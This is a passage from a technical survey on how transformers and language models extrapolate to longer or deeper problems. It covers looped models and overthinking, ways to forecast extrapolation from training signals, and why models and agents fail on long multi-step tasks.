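In Kohli and colleagues' models, the correct entity's lead over its strongest competitor grew with each loop, peaked and then shrank at every chain length. The peak was lower for longer chains, so extra loops could more easily make those answers wrong. Researchers call this decline overthinking. Training with random loop counts slowed it. Re-injecting the input had reduced overthinking in earlier recurrent networks but did not solve it in these models.

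Training checks the answer only after the loops it uses, so nothing in training requires the block to keep a correct answer unchanged in later loops. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) treats reaching a correct answer and keeping it as separate abilities. *Right Direction, Wrong Step* (2026) examines whether a harmful loop moves the vectors in the wrong direction or too far in the right one. If the loop moves them too far, a smaller step could help.

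One remedy is to train the model to reach a fixed point, where another loop changes nothing. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) argues that a model can run indefinitely without overthinking only if its fixed points attract nearby states, so that small errors shrink. The fixed points must also depend on the input, since otherwise every question would lead to the same answer, and be robust to changes in the parameters.

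Several methods follow this approach. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) scales the updates inside the block and stops when the vectors no longer change, so it needs no extra module to decide when to stop. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) also keeps all vectors at length 1 so that they can't grow without limit. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the loss that pushes the model towards stable fixed points. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, this greatly reduced the drop in accuracy at high loop counts and also raised the peak accuracy.

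### Gated memory and decay

Converging to a fixed point suits problems that end in an answer, but a simulation's state has to keep changing. *LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) studied simulation with Rule 30, which updates a row of 64 zeros and ones. Each cell takes its left neighbour's value if the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, and the opposite of that value otherwise. The models used one loop per update and were trained on 1 to 12 updates.

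A plain looped transformer stayed above 95% accuracy only up to somewhere between 18 and 31 updates, depending on the seed, and got no rows right at 60. LSTM-UT adds a gated memory c, which changes in each loop as

c ← f · c + i · c′

where c′ is new content. The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1, and the model computes them from its current vectors, so it can decide what to keep and what to write. With this memory, it got 99.7% of rows entirely right at 60 updates.

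A much simpler change worked as well. When the plain model multiplied its old vectors by 0.9 in each loop before adding the block's update, it got 99.6% right at 60 updates. If the block doesn't change an error, this decay shrinks it to about a tenth after 22 loops. Re-injection without decay failed by 25 updates, and gating the plain model's updates failed by 23.

Gates helped more with memory. After up to 20 updates, LSTM-UT recalled 68% of earlier rows correctly, compared with 54% for the plain model with or without decay.

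Sixty updates is five times the training depth, while Kohli and colleagues' model went from 16 links to 24. But Rule 30 is easier in some ways, because each update applies the same eight-case rule to neighbouring cells and the right number of loops is known. A model that follows a chain has to find the next relation in its input and then the right fact among the 2,000 it has stored.

### How far extra loops can help

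*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) proves when extra loops help and when they do harm, for a simplified transformer and a single task. The task is to determine whether a path connects each pair of points in a network of N points.

The input is a matrix P that links each point to itself and its neighbours. Each loop cubes the matrix, so t loops cover paths of 3ᵗ links, much like the doubling shortcut for chains given in the input. After t loops, the model holds

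Hₜ = E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) · (P^(3ᵗ) − E)

where every entry of E is 1/N, so E contains no information about connections. The second term contains all the information about the network, and γ is a number that training determines. If γ were exactly 1, extra loops would never do harm. But training settles on

γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3ᴷ − 1))

where K is the number of training loops, δ is the average squared error that remains in P^(3ᴷ), and κ is the average number of separate pieces in the training networks, minus one. As long as some error remains, shrinking the network term slightly lowers the loss, so γ ends up just below 1. The exponent roughly triples with every loop, and the small shrinkage eventually erases the network term. All points then look equally connected, and the model reports paths that don't exist.

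In the paper's example, the model was trained with 3 loops on eight separate paths of 4 points each, then tested on two separate paths of 16 points. For these numbers, δ/κ is about 0.0002, and by the formulas the network term keeps 99.98% of its weight after 3 loops, 99% after 6, 61% after 10 and 22% after 11. False connections appear once the weight falls below one third. The theorem also requires at least 6 loops for information to spread along 16 points, so it guarantees correct answers from 6 to 10 loops. In the experiment, the model solved the test with 6 loops, but it missed connections with too few loops and produced false ones with too many.

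For the general result, Yang and colleagues measure a network's hardness by the number of loops that the theorem requires for it. If the hardest training networks have hardness H, then a single loop count T, chosen from the training data alone, solves every test network of hardness below T. For large H, and for training data that meet a further technical condition, the gain T − K grows in proportion to

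H · 3^(K − H)

so each additional training loop roughly triples it. Even if K only just matches H, training on long paths of s points is enough to solve paths of nearly s² points.

The theorem assumes attention without softmax, a block without feed-forward layers, unlimited training data and symmetric starting parameters. The number of points stays the same in training and testing, so the input never gets longer. More training loops also make learning harder. From one starting value of γ, models with up to 4 loops reached the best solution, while models with 6 or 8 loops hardly improved with the same amount of computation.

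Shrinkage causes the failure here, although decay prevented failure on Rule 30. The difference is probably that the Rule 30 models rewrite the whole row in every loop, while nothing in this model restores lost information about the network. A small bias that is harmless at the training depth could build up in other looped models too, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Evidence from language models

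The clearest tests in language models use Ouro, a model family pretrained with four loops. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that adding loops alone makes Ouro worse. The 1.4-billion-parameter version scored 44.0% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, with 4 loops, 35.8% with 8 and 16.7% with 16. The team then added small trained modules that adjust the size and direction of each loop's update, which kept the score at about 43% from 4 to 16 loops. On grade-school mathematics, a version of the method scored 72% with 4 loops and 73% with 32, so the extra loops no longer lowered the score but hardly raised it.

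*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) tested depth directly by training the same Ouro model, with eight loops, on chains of up to 8 statements about who lies and who tells the truth. For example, one person is honest, a second vouches for the first, and a third calls the second a liar. The model has to decide whether the last person tells the truth. On chains of 9 to 16 statements, it got 72.6% right. Qwen3.5-4B, a one-pass model with three times the parameters, got 50.0%, which is chance, and four times as much training didn't raise it above that. On a task about five people swapping objects, where guessing gives 20%, the Ouro model scored 63.7% at the same depths and Qwen scored about 34%.

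Gan and colleagues trained the model to give the right answer after every loop, a method that had ruined extrapolation in Chen's network task. They didn't test whether supervising only the last loop would do better on the deeper problems, so supervising every loop may still have reduced accuracy somewhat.

Ouro reached these greater depths with the eight loops it had trained on, and further loops didn't help. On a broader set of about 10,000 questions, accuracy fell from 72.0% with 8 loops to 70.1% with 16. Pretraining with loops seems necessary, because adding them to SmolLM2, an ordinary language model of similar size, brought no gain. Language models can therefore extrapolate somewhat in depth on two artificial tasks. But running more loops than in training didn't help Ouro solve deeper problems in these experiments, although it did help Kohli and colleagues' small models.

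## Can extrapolation be predicted from training signals?

Testing a model on longer or deeper problems is the surest way to find out whether it extrapolates. But such tests are expensive, and for some hard problems nobody knows the right answers. A forecast would be cheaper if it could use signals developers already observe, such as training loss and accuracy, attention patterns, or results on inputs slightly longer than the training window.

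### Loss and accuracy in the training range

Early training records predict performance on familiar data well. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) covers 23,788 runs in six combinations of architecture and dataset. Its statistical models predicted final accuracy from each run's settings and its loss, accuracy, gradients and weight sizes in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). A single epoch provided most of the predictive power.

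For longer inputs, the same records are much less useful, because runs that look alike in training can behave very differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small RoPE transformers at each of many model sizes, varying only the seed. For addition, with reversed answers and index hints, they trained 200 seeds per size on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. For counting from one number to another, they trained 250 seeds per size on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on 60.

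At many sizes, the scores on longer inputs formed two clusters, one high and one low. This matches the large differences between seeds in earlier work on addition. If every run is nearly perfect in the training range, accuracy there doesn't predict which cluster a run will fall into. In the extreme case, single-layer counting models of every width were nearly perfect at length 30 and failed at length 60 on every seed.

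Exact match could have created the two clusters artificially, because on long answers it magnifies small differences in per-digit accuracy. So the runs were also scored by the highest loss on any token in each answer, averaged over all answers. This score changes smoothly as a model improves, but the addition runs still formed two clusters. On counting, the failing runs were more spread out.

A similar split appeared in a language model. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-0.5B random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, then trained 80 copies further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format, and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The copies' losses on the questions also formed clusters, but the distribution of their training losses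 had a single smooth peak. This experiment tested answer format and not length, but it shows that models with similar training losses can have very different abilities.

### Why a single run seems to jump

Suppose the chance of landing in the high cluster is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four model sizes. The chance rises steadily, but a researcher who trains one model per size sees only successes and failures. About 54% of such researchers would see a single jump from failure to success, though not all at the same size. Another 39% would see performance drop at least once as size increases, and 8% would see no change.

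Using the same seed at every size doesn't solve this, because one seed gives unrelated starting weights to models of different sizes. In the counting experiments, some seeds produced a sudden jump and others a nearly straight line, even with the same data and training settings.

The most common score can also jump from the low cluster to the high one when successful runs begin to outnumber failures, while the average score changes more gradually. On addition, the chance that a run got at least 20% of sums right rose gradually with model size, as did the average score of those runs. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where highly successful runs suddenly appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret this step as marking the minimum capacity for the task. Successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes.

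A forecaster should therefore estimate two things separately: the chance of success p and the average score s of a successful run. If failed runs score f on average, then

average score = p · s + (1 − p) · f

and the two estimates can move in opposite directions. When the researchers made four-layer counting models wider, the average score first fell and then rose. Among runs that scored above 50%, the average rose throughout, so the initial fall came from a lower chance of success. From the overall average alone, we might have concluded that wider models count less well, when they were only less likely to learn a rule that works on longer sequences.

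Estimating p, the chance that a run succeeds, takes many runs. After three failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on p is still 63%, and after ten it is 26%. Developers of large models can rarely afford even three full training runs. The estimate also applies to a group of runs and doesn't identify which of them will succeed.

### Warning signs in a run's history

The history of a training signal may be more informative than its latest value. Monin (2026) tested this in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, using small image networks that sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. In training, a coloured pixel in the corner also indicated the correct class. Many networks learned to rely on the pixel, and their accuracy on images without it then fell behind.

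Monin trained a simple predictor to warn of this gap up to 200 training steps before it opened. Its input was the last 100 steps of nine quantities, including loss, confidence and gradient size, all measured on images with the pixel. On a test where guessing gives 50%, it was right 74% of the time with this history and 63% with only the current values. In runs where no gap ever opened, it gave a false alarm about 3% of the time with the full history, compared with 75% to 82% with only the current values.

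But accuracy dropped to 58% when Monin applied the same predictor to a different architecture. The method also needs earlier runs in which someone measured the failure directly, so a version for length would have to learn from models already tested on long inputs.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well language models and other methods forecast the later course of 682 public training runs. No method could reliably tell in advance which runs would fail. The telemetry study predicted failed training more successfully, probably because its runs came from a few controlled settings and its predictor had learned from many similar runs. Both studies concern failures during training, which should be easier to predict from training records than failures on longer inputs.

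### Attention patterns on familiar data

Two models with the same training accuracy can work differently inside. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets. Either of two rules could classify the training strings correctly. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. Each training string satisfied both rules, like `(())()`, or neither, like `(()((`. Strings that satisfy only the counting rule, such as `())(`, appeared only in the test.

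All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, 24% of the models followed the counting rule every time, and 10% followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. The rest were less consistent. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule.

To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers examined how its attention heads behaved at the end of familiar strings. Some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. This never happens in a properly nested string, so such a head might be a sign of the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. About a third of the models that followed this rule had no such head, so the test missed them.

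Training settings were an even better guide when similar models had already been tested. Given a random nesting model and a random other model, a predictor using the attention heads ranked the nesting model higher 85% of the time, and one using depth, width and weight decay did so 95% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. For combinations of depth and weight decay that the predictors had not seen before, the heads were the better guide, with a score of 73% compared with 54% for the training settings.

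The heads didn't always behave the same way on unfamiliar strings. The most common kind, called sign-matching, favours positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones if that is also true at the end of the string, and otherwise favours the rest. All the unfamiliar strings end with equal numbers of each, so these heads should have avoided positions with too many closing brackets, but a quarter of them consistently favoured those positions.

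The heads don't necessarily help the model apply the rule they predict, either. When Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens, accuracy on familiar strings dropped by only 0.6% on average. On unfamiliar strings, the change made models follow the nesting rule better if their heads were sign-matching on those strings, and worse if their heads always favoured positions with too many closing brackets. A head can be useful for predicting that a model will follow the rule even if it interferes with the rule, as long as the two tend to occur together. But this gives less reason to expect the same link in a very different model.

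A second experiment used 79 language models that differed essentially only in their seed, so training settings could not predict which ones would generalize. The models had to turn statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with moving either the main auxiliary verb, which is correct, or the first one. For "The dog that can't swim can run", the correct rule gives a question starting with "Can", while the other gives one starting with "Can't". Of the models with an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, 76% mostly chose the right verb in unfamiliar ones. Of all the models that mostly chose the right verb in unfamiliar sentences, 85% had such a head.

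These experiments tested which rule a model chose on unfamiliar bracket strings that were no longer than those in training. Success on longer inputs could be harder to predict this way, because the familiar bracket strings already contained the feature that mattered, a position with too many closing brackets. A model that will fail at 80 tokens because its attention spreads out, or because its RoPE angles become unfamiliar, could have a perfect attention pattern at 40. The closest evidence on length comes from Cai and colleagues, whose addition models came closer to the length range of a related task when the two tasks relied on similar attention heads. That comparison requires a related task with longer training examples.

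### Accuracy just past the training window

A developer could also test a model on slightly longer inputs and hope that the result holds at greater lengths. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (Goo, Yun and Jung, 2026) reports results for individual seeds at several lengths, which can be used to check whether it does. The model combines recurrence with attention to nearby tokens, so it isn't a standard transformer. It reads digits from 0 to 4 and keeps a running total modulo 5, a task where guessing gives 20% accuracy. It was trained on sequences of 1 to 40 digits. The table shows accuracy in percent for the basic version.

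| Seed | Length 40 | Length 80 | Length 160 | Length 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 98.9 | 83.4 | 58.6 | 34.3 |
| 43 | 100.0 | 85.6 | 23.6 | 19.3 |
| 44 | 98.3 | 44.1 | 19.5 | 21.8 |
| 45 | 99.0 | 86.3 | 53.5 | 25.7 |
| 46 | 98.1 | 33.1 | 18.4 | 21.3 |
| 47 | 98.4 | 86.6 | 33.0 | 17.7 |
| 48 | 98.4 | 65.2 | 26.4 | 20.4 |

Accuracy in the training range again predicted extrapolation poorly. At length 40, seed 47 got only one more answer right out of 1,024 than seed 44, but at length 80, seed 47 scored 87% and seed 44 scored 44%. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss at length 40 raised the average at length 80 from 69% to 75%, but the average at length 160 stayed at 33%.

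Accuracy at length 80 was a better predictor, mainly of failure. The three weakest seeds at that length scored close to chance at length 160. The four strongest scored between 83% and 87% at length 80, but ranged from 24% to 59% at length 160. Goo and colleagues also trained three other versions of the model with the same seeds, for a total of 28 models. Sixteen of these scored below 75% at length 80, and all but one scored 27% or less at length 160. The other twelve ranged from 20% to 59% at length 160. At length 320, no model exceeded 35%.

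A short test can detect only errors that have already begun, which may be why good results carried over less reliably than bad ones. The same happened to a transformer in dropout experiments by Vasylenko and colleagues. One copy of SmolLM3 still retrieved most planted items at twice its training length but very few at four times.

Extrapolation also seemed to depend on the seed. Each seed gave all four versions the same starting values for their shared parameters and the same training sequences. At length 160, the models from seeds 42, 45 and 47 averaged 47%, while those from the other four seeds averaged 20%, no better than guessing. Seed 43 did well at length 80 in the basic version but failed at 160 in all four. If this pattern holds more widely, results from one version of a model could help predict how another version with the same seed will perform. The evidence is weak, because there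 were only seven seeds and the pattern was visible only after the fact.

The timing of the test also matters, because extrapolation can peak partway through training and then decline. In the models that Vasylenko and colleagues trained from scratch, loss on long texts began to rise at about the same stage as task scores began to fall, so a developer could have used either measure to detect the decline as it happened. But a forecast made while performance was still improving would have been too optimistic.

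An early test can also underestimate how well a model will eventually extrapolate. Bracket models that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after they had mastered the familiar strings. By the end of training, only 53% of the models in that study had settled firmly on either rule. Behaviour on unfamiliar data can therefore keep changing after accuracy on familiar data has levelled off.

### Predicting from the task or from the run

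Forecasts based on the task can be made without a training run. The theory of C-RASP programs had already done well in its own experiments at sorting tasks by whether transformers extrapolate on them. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared it with six other theories in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256. For each task they did 135 runs, covering every combination of three model sizes, nine positional encodings and five seeds. A task counted as solved if at least one run's accuracy, adjusted for guessing on most tasks, stayed above 90% at every size.

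C-RASP correctly predicted the outcome on 13 of 16 tasks. Always predicting failure would have been right on 10, and none of the five other theories that cover all 16 did better than that. The remaining theory applies to only six of the tasks and was right on five.

C-RASP's predictions held for eight of the nine tasks it classed as hard and five of the seven it classed as easy. The hard task it got wrong was a simple lookup of what followed an earlier symbol. Transformers solved it by matching content, which C-RASP doesn't model. The two easy tasks it got wrong both involved brackets with limited nesting. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, models had extrapolated on such brackets, but only to three times the training length instead of eight.

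Even a correct prediction of success may not apply to a typical run. C-RASP has a program for matching brackets of a single type nested to any depth, but only one of the 135 models trained on this task extrapolated. The models covered 27 combinations of size and encoding, and even in the combination that produced the success, the other seeds failed.

Altabaa and colleagues also trained separate models at each size up to 256 to test whether a standard transformer could learn each task at that size. This training signal matched the extrapolation results on 13 of the 16 tasks, the same number as C-RASP. It requires training on long inputs, so it isn't a practical way to predict extrapolation, but it suggests that many failures to extrapolate occur on tasks that transformers struggle to learn at any length. On parity, for example, the models couldn't even fit their training data.

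In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) predict extrapolation with a score for each pair of task and positional encoding. They fit the position-based scores of one attention head to a short version of the task, then extend them to a greater length. The predictive score is the share of new positions at which attention still peaks on the right token. With RoPE, it is 1 for attending to the previous token and 0 for copying the first half of the input, where the distance to the right token grows with length.

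This score perfectly separated the pairs that extrapolated from those that didn't across 2,625 measurements on trained single-head models. But Han and colleagues found that it was no better than existing rules of thumb about which encodings suit which tasks. The score also excludes tasks that depend on the content of the tokens, such as addition and sorting.

*Boule or Baguette?* (2026) trains models to judge whether two items are related without writing any reasoning, using pairs that are only a few steps apart. It estimates that accuracy on more distant pairs falls at a rate of roughly 1/B², where B is a measure of the task's breadth. The measured rate was close to this, especially for the most distant pairs.

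Theories of the required training length are harder to use for forecasting. No method can compute that length for all C-RASP programs. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* adds that the required length could be impractically long even for a training method that always finds the simplest rule that fits the training data.

Knowledge of the task is most useful for ruling out extrapolation before training. Where the theory allows extrapolation, repeated training runs can be used to estimate how likely it is, and a test just past the training window can eliminate many of the runs that fail to extrapolate. None of these methods reliably identifies a run that will keep working far beyond the lengths tested.

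Extrapolation is even harder to predict for large language models, because their training data and methods also affect which tasks they can do. Altabaa and colleagues tested five such models on 17 tasks with reasoning switched off. At size 128, the models solved only two of the tasks. They failed to identify which of two symbols was more common, although small transformers trained on that task extrapolated to eight times their training length. Predictions based on C-RASP were correct for 12 of the 17 tasks, while predicting failure on every task would have been correct for 15. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 (2025) solved most of the tasks up to size 128. The theories in this comparison cover only a single pass through the layers, so they do not apply to that result.

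## Why do language models fail at long tasks whose every step they can do?

A language model that writes out its reasoning can break a long task into many short steps. It may get nearly every step right and still fail the whole task, partly because even a small chance of error at each step makes at least one error likely over enough steps.

### How rare errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that any error ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. Setting this equal to s and solving for t gives the length that the model completes with probability s:

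t = ln s / ln p

At s = 0.5, the length is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 steps for p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, the length is about 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Yann LeCun started from similar assumptions in his slides for a 2023 debate, but he called models that write one token at a time "doomed".

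To find a failure to extrapolate, we have to check whether the model gets later steps wrong more often than earlier ones, because a constant error rate per step does not count as one.

### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task for this purpose. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In every turn of the conversation, the model received one word, looked up its value, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. The prompt contained all the necessary knowledge and the instructions for each step, so the model only had to carry them out.

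The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and didn't let them write any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word, but larger models still went longer without a mistake. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 95% per turn.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so mistakes carried forward from earlier turns don't fully explain the decline. The simple formula doesn't describe this decline.

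The models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly, and it declined much faster when they also had to look up each number. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models of the same sizes could keep a count reliably if each turn only added 1, so keeping a running number isn't enough to cause the failure.

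Keeping the total up to date still matters for agents, models that act through software tools. In *Parsing the Stream* (2026), an agent had to combine 120 values. It succeeded in all ten runs when it received a summary with the current totals, even when it also received the full history. When the summary listed every value but left out the totals, it succeeded in only four of ten runs.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

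Accuracy may have fallen in later turns because the text was longer or because it contained the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even with a fully correct history, so longer text did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely reason is that models learn in training to continue a text in the most probable way, and another mistake is probable after a history full of them.

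Larger models solved only the first problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and another model with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of errors planted in the history rose.

Thinking did solve the problem of self-conditioning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, trains thinking models to reason at length before they answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 regardless of how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. The training may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern. It may also help that the software removes old reasoning from the conversation, so the model works out each turn afresh. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps without this kind of training still showed self-conditioning.

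Asking the models to check their earlier totals did not reliably fix the problem. The Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and the Qwen3 thinking models made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting all but the latest few turns worked better, and is possible in this task because the last total contains everything the model needs. Some scratchpads for small transformers also hide old steps, mainly to keep the input similar to those in training, but deleting old turns in this task also removes the bad examples.

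Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in published records of failed agent runs. They estimate that mistakes resembling self-conditioning contributed to about 20% of failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third. These figures come from their own reading of the records, and they acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

### How many steps fit into one answer

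In another version of the task, models got many words at once and had to give only the final total. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, couldn't handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, could handle over 100.

The table shows the largest number of words at which each of four thinking models was still right at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the error rate that would produce this result, calculated with the formula.

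| Model | Words added | Implied errors per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 19 |

GPT-5 handled 18 times as many words as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their implied accuracies per step differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. All four models are from 2025, so the table is weak evidence of the limits of current models.

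A network can add many numbers in parallel, so adding a list of numbers doesn't strictly require one step after another. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which a fixed number of layers probably can't compute at every length. Without written reasoning, the models failed to multiply even two matrices, but with it they could multiply many more.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

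A few months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) had drawn a much more pessimistic conclusion from failures on long puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested thinking models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

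On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, it did so at around eight disks, or 255 moves. Near that point the models also began to produce shorter reasoning, although they had room for much more. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

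In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks doesn't fit into the 64,000 tokens the models were allowed, and models sometimes cut a long list short on purpose. In River Crossing, pairs of one actor and one talent agent have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple group had counted those cases as failures. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one.

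Lawsen was right about River Crossing. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the token limit can't explain failures at eight or nine disks, as Lawsen concedes. The 255 moves needed for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens to list, and the first wrong move typically came after 40 or 50 moves. The same few lines of code work for 3 disks or 15, so the programs show that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out.

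*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the role of output length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so long outputs were not the only problem. Errors could still accumulate across requests, because a run succeeded only if every request did.

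A constant error rate per move would explain much of the collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which would roughly square the success rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of puzzles with eight disks, so it would solve about 3% with nine. The researchers made 25 attempts at each size, so they would average less than one success with nine disks and often see none. An abrupt collapse is therefore no evidence of a sudden loss of ability.

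However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, which a constant error rate doesn't explain. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly earlier when it always chose the most probable token, at eight disks instead of nine, so the errors didn't come mainly from random choices between tokens.

River Crossing differs in that the difficulty is finding a valid move, and the number of moves hardly matters. With three pairs, the shortest solution has only 11 moves, but models often went wrong by the fourth. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

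Shojaee and colleagues showed that the thinking models of early 2025 made mistakes in long procedures, even when they were given the method and had plenty of room to write. They also found that the models thought less on larger puzzles, which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues confirmed. But the evidence doesn't support a fundamental limit on reasoning. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models knew the plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves, but then failed to keep executing it. This explanation fits the Tower of Hanoi results well but fits the River Crossing results poorly.

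### Where agents break down

Realistic tasks seldom repeat one operation. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied them in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* using HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens short tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one. They collected over 3,100 attempts, mainly by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

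Success fell sharply after a few extensions in all four areas, and earlier on the web than in databases or operating systems. On the robot tasks, the GPT-5 model succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. Claude's success rate fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%.

Independent errors can't easily account for such a steep drop. At 93% per subtask, it would take about 12 subtasks to bring success down to 41%, and the simulation had only three cubes to move. One recorded failure suggests a better explanation. The robot arm picked up a cube and then tried to pick up a second without putting down the first. This mistake can't happen with a single cube, so the longer task required something that the short one didn't test.

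The decline on the web and operating-system tasks may also look steeper than it is. Wang and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a first run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so its scores would have dropped a little on a second run even at the same length.

The researchers used a language model to sort the failures into seven types, such as planning errors, forgotten instructions and information lost from memory. In one case, a web agent found the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, but left the page without reporting it and kept navigating until it reached its 60-step limit. Planning and memory problems accounted for a large share of the failures. The model's labels matched a human annotator's well on a sample of 40 failures, but two human annotators agreed less well with each other, so the exact shares are uncertain.

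*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) argues that a falling success rate isn't enough to explain why long tasks fail. It proposes comparing each result with the one predicted from the agent's performance on the separate stages.

Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code that simulates events in 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score on one task fell to about a fifth of its short-task level at 13 steps. The decline was much smaller when the same model ran in Codex CLI, a program that lets it work as a coding agent, so the decline depends partly on the software around the model.

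Agents can also recover from errors that the simple formula counts as failures of the whole task. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten errors leaves an unrepaired error at one step in a thousand, which extends its 50% length from 69 steps to 693. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 77 tasks and found that many runs kept making progress for a long time, so they didn't end with the first error, but they never reached a complete solution.

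### Comparison with small transformers

The drop in accuracy at turn 100 after a correct history most closely resembles a failure of length extrapolation, because the same step becomes less reliable as the text grows, as it does in small transformers. But a hundred short turns probably take up only a few thousand tokens, well within these models' training windows, so the drop isn't a failure to extrapolate in the strict sense.

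The limit of about six additions without written reasoning resembles failures on deeper inputs, such as those of Claude Opus 4.5 when it followed links through tables in one pass.

Self-conditioning has no counterpart in models that answer in a single pass. The closest thing is the error avalanche in self-training, where a model trains on its own wrong answers. But in self-conditioning, the wrong answers affect only the current conversation, and deleting them helps.

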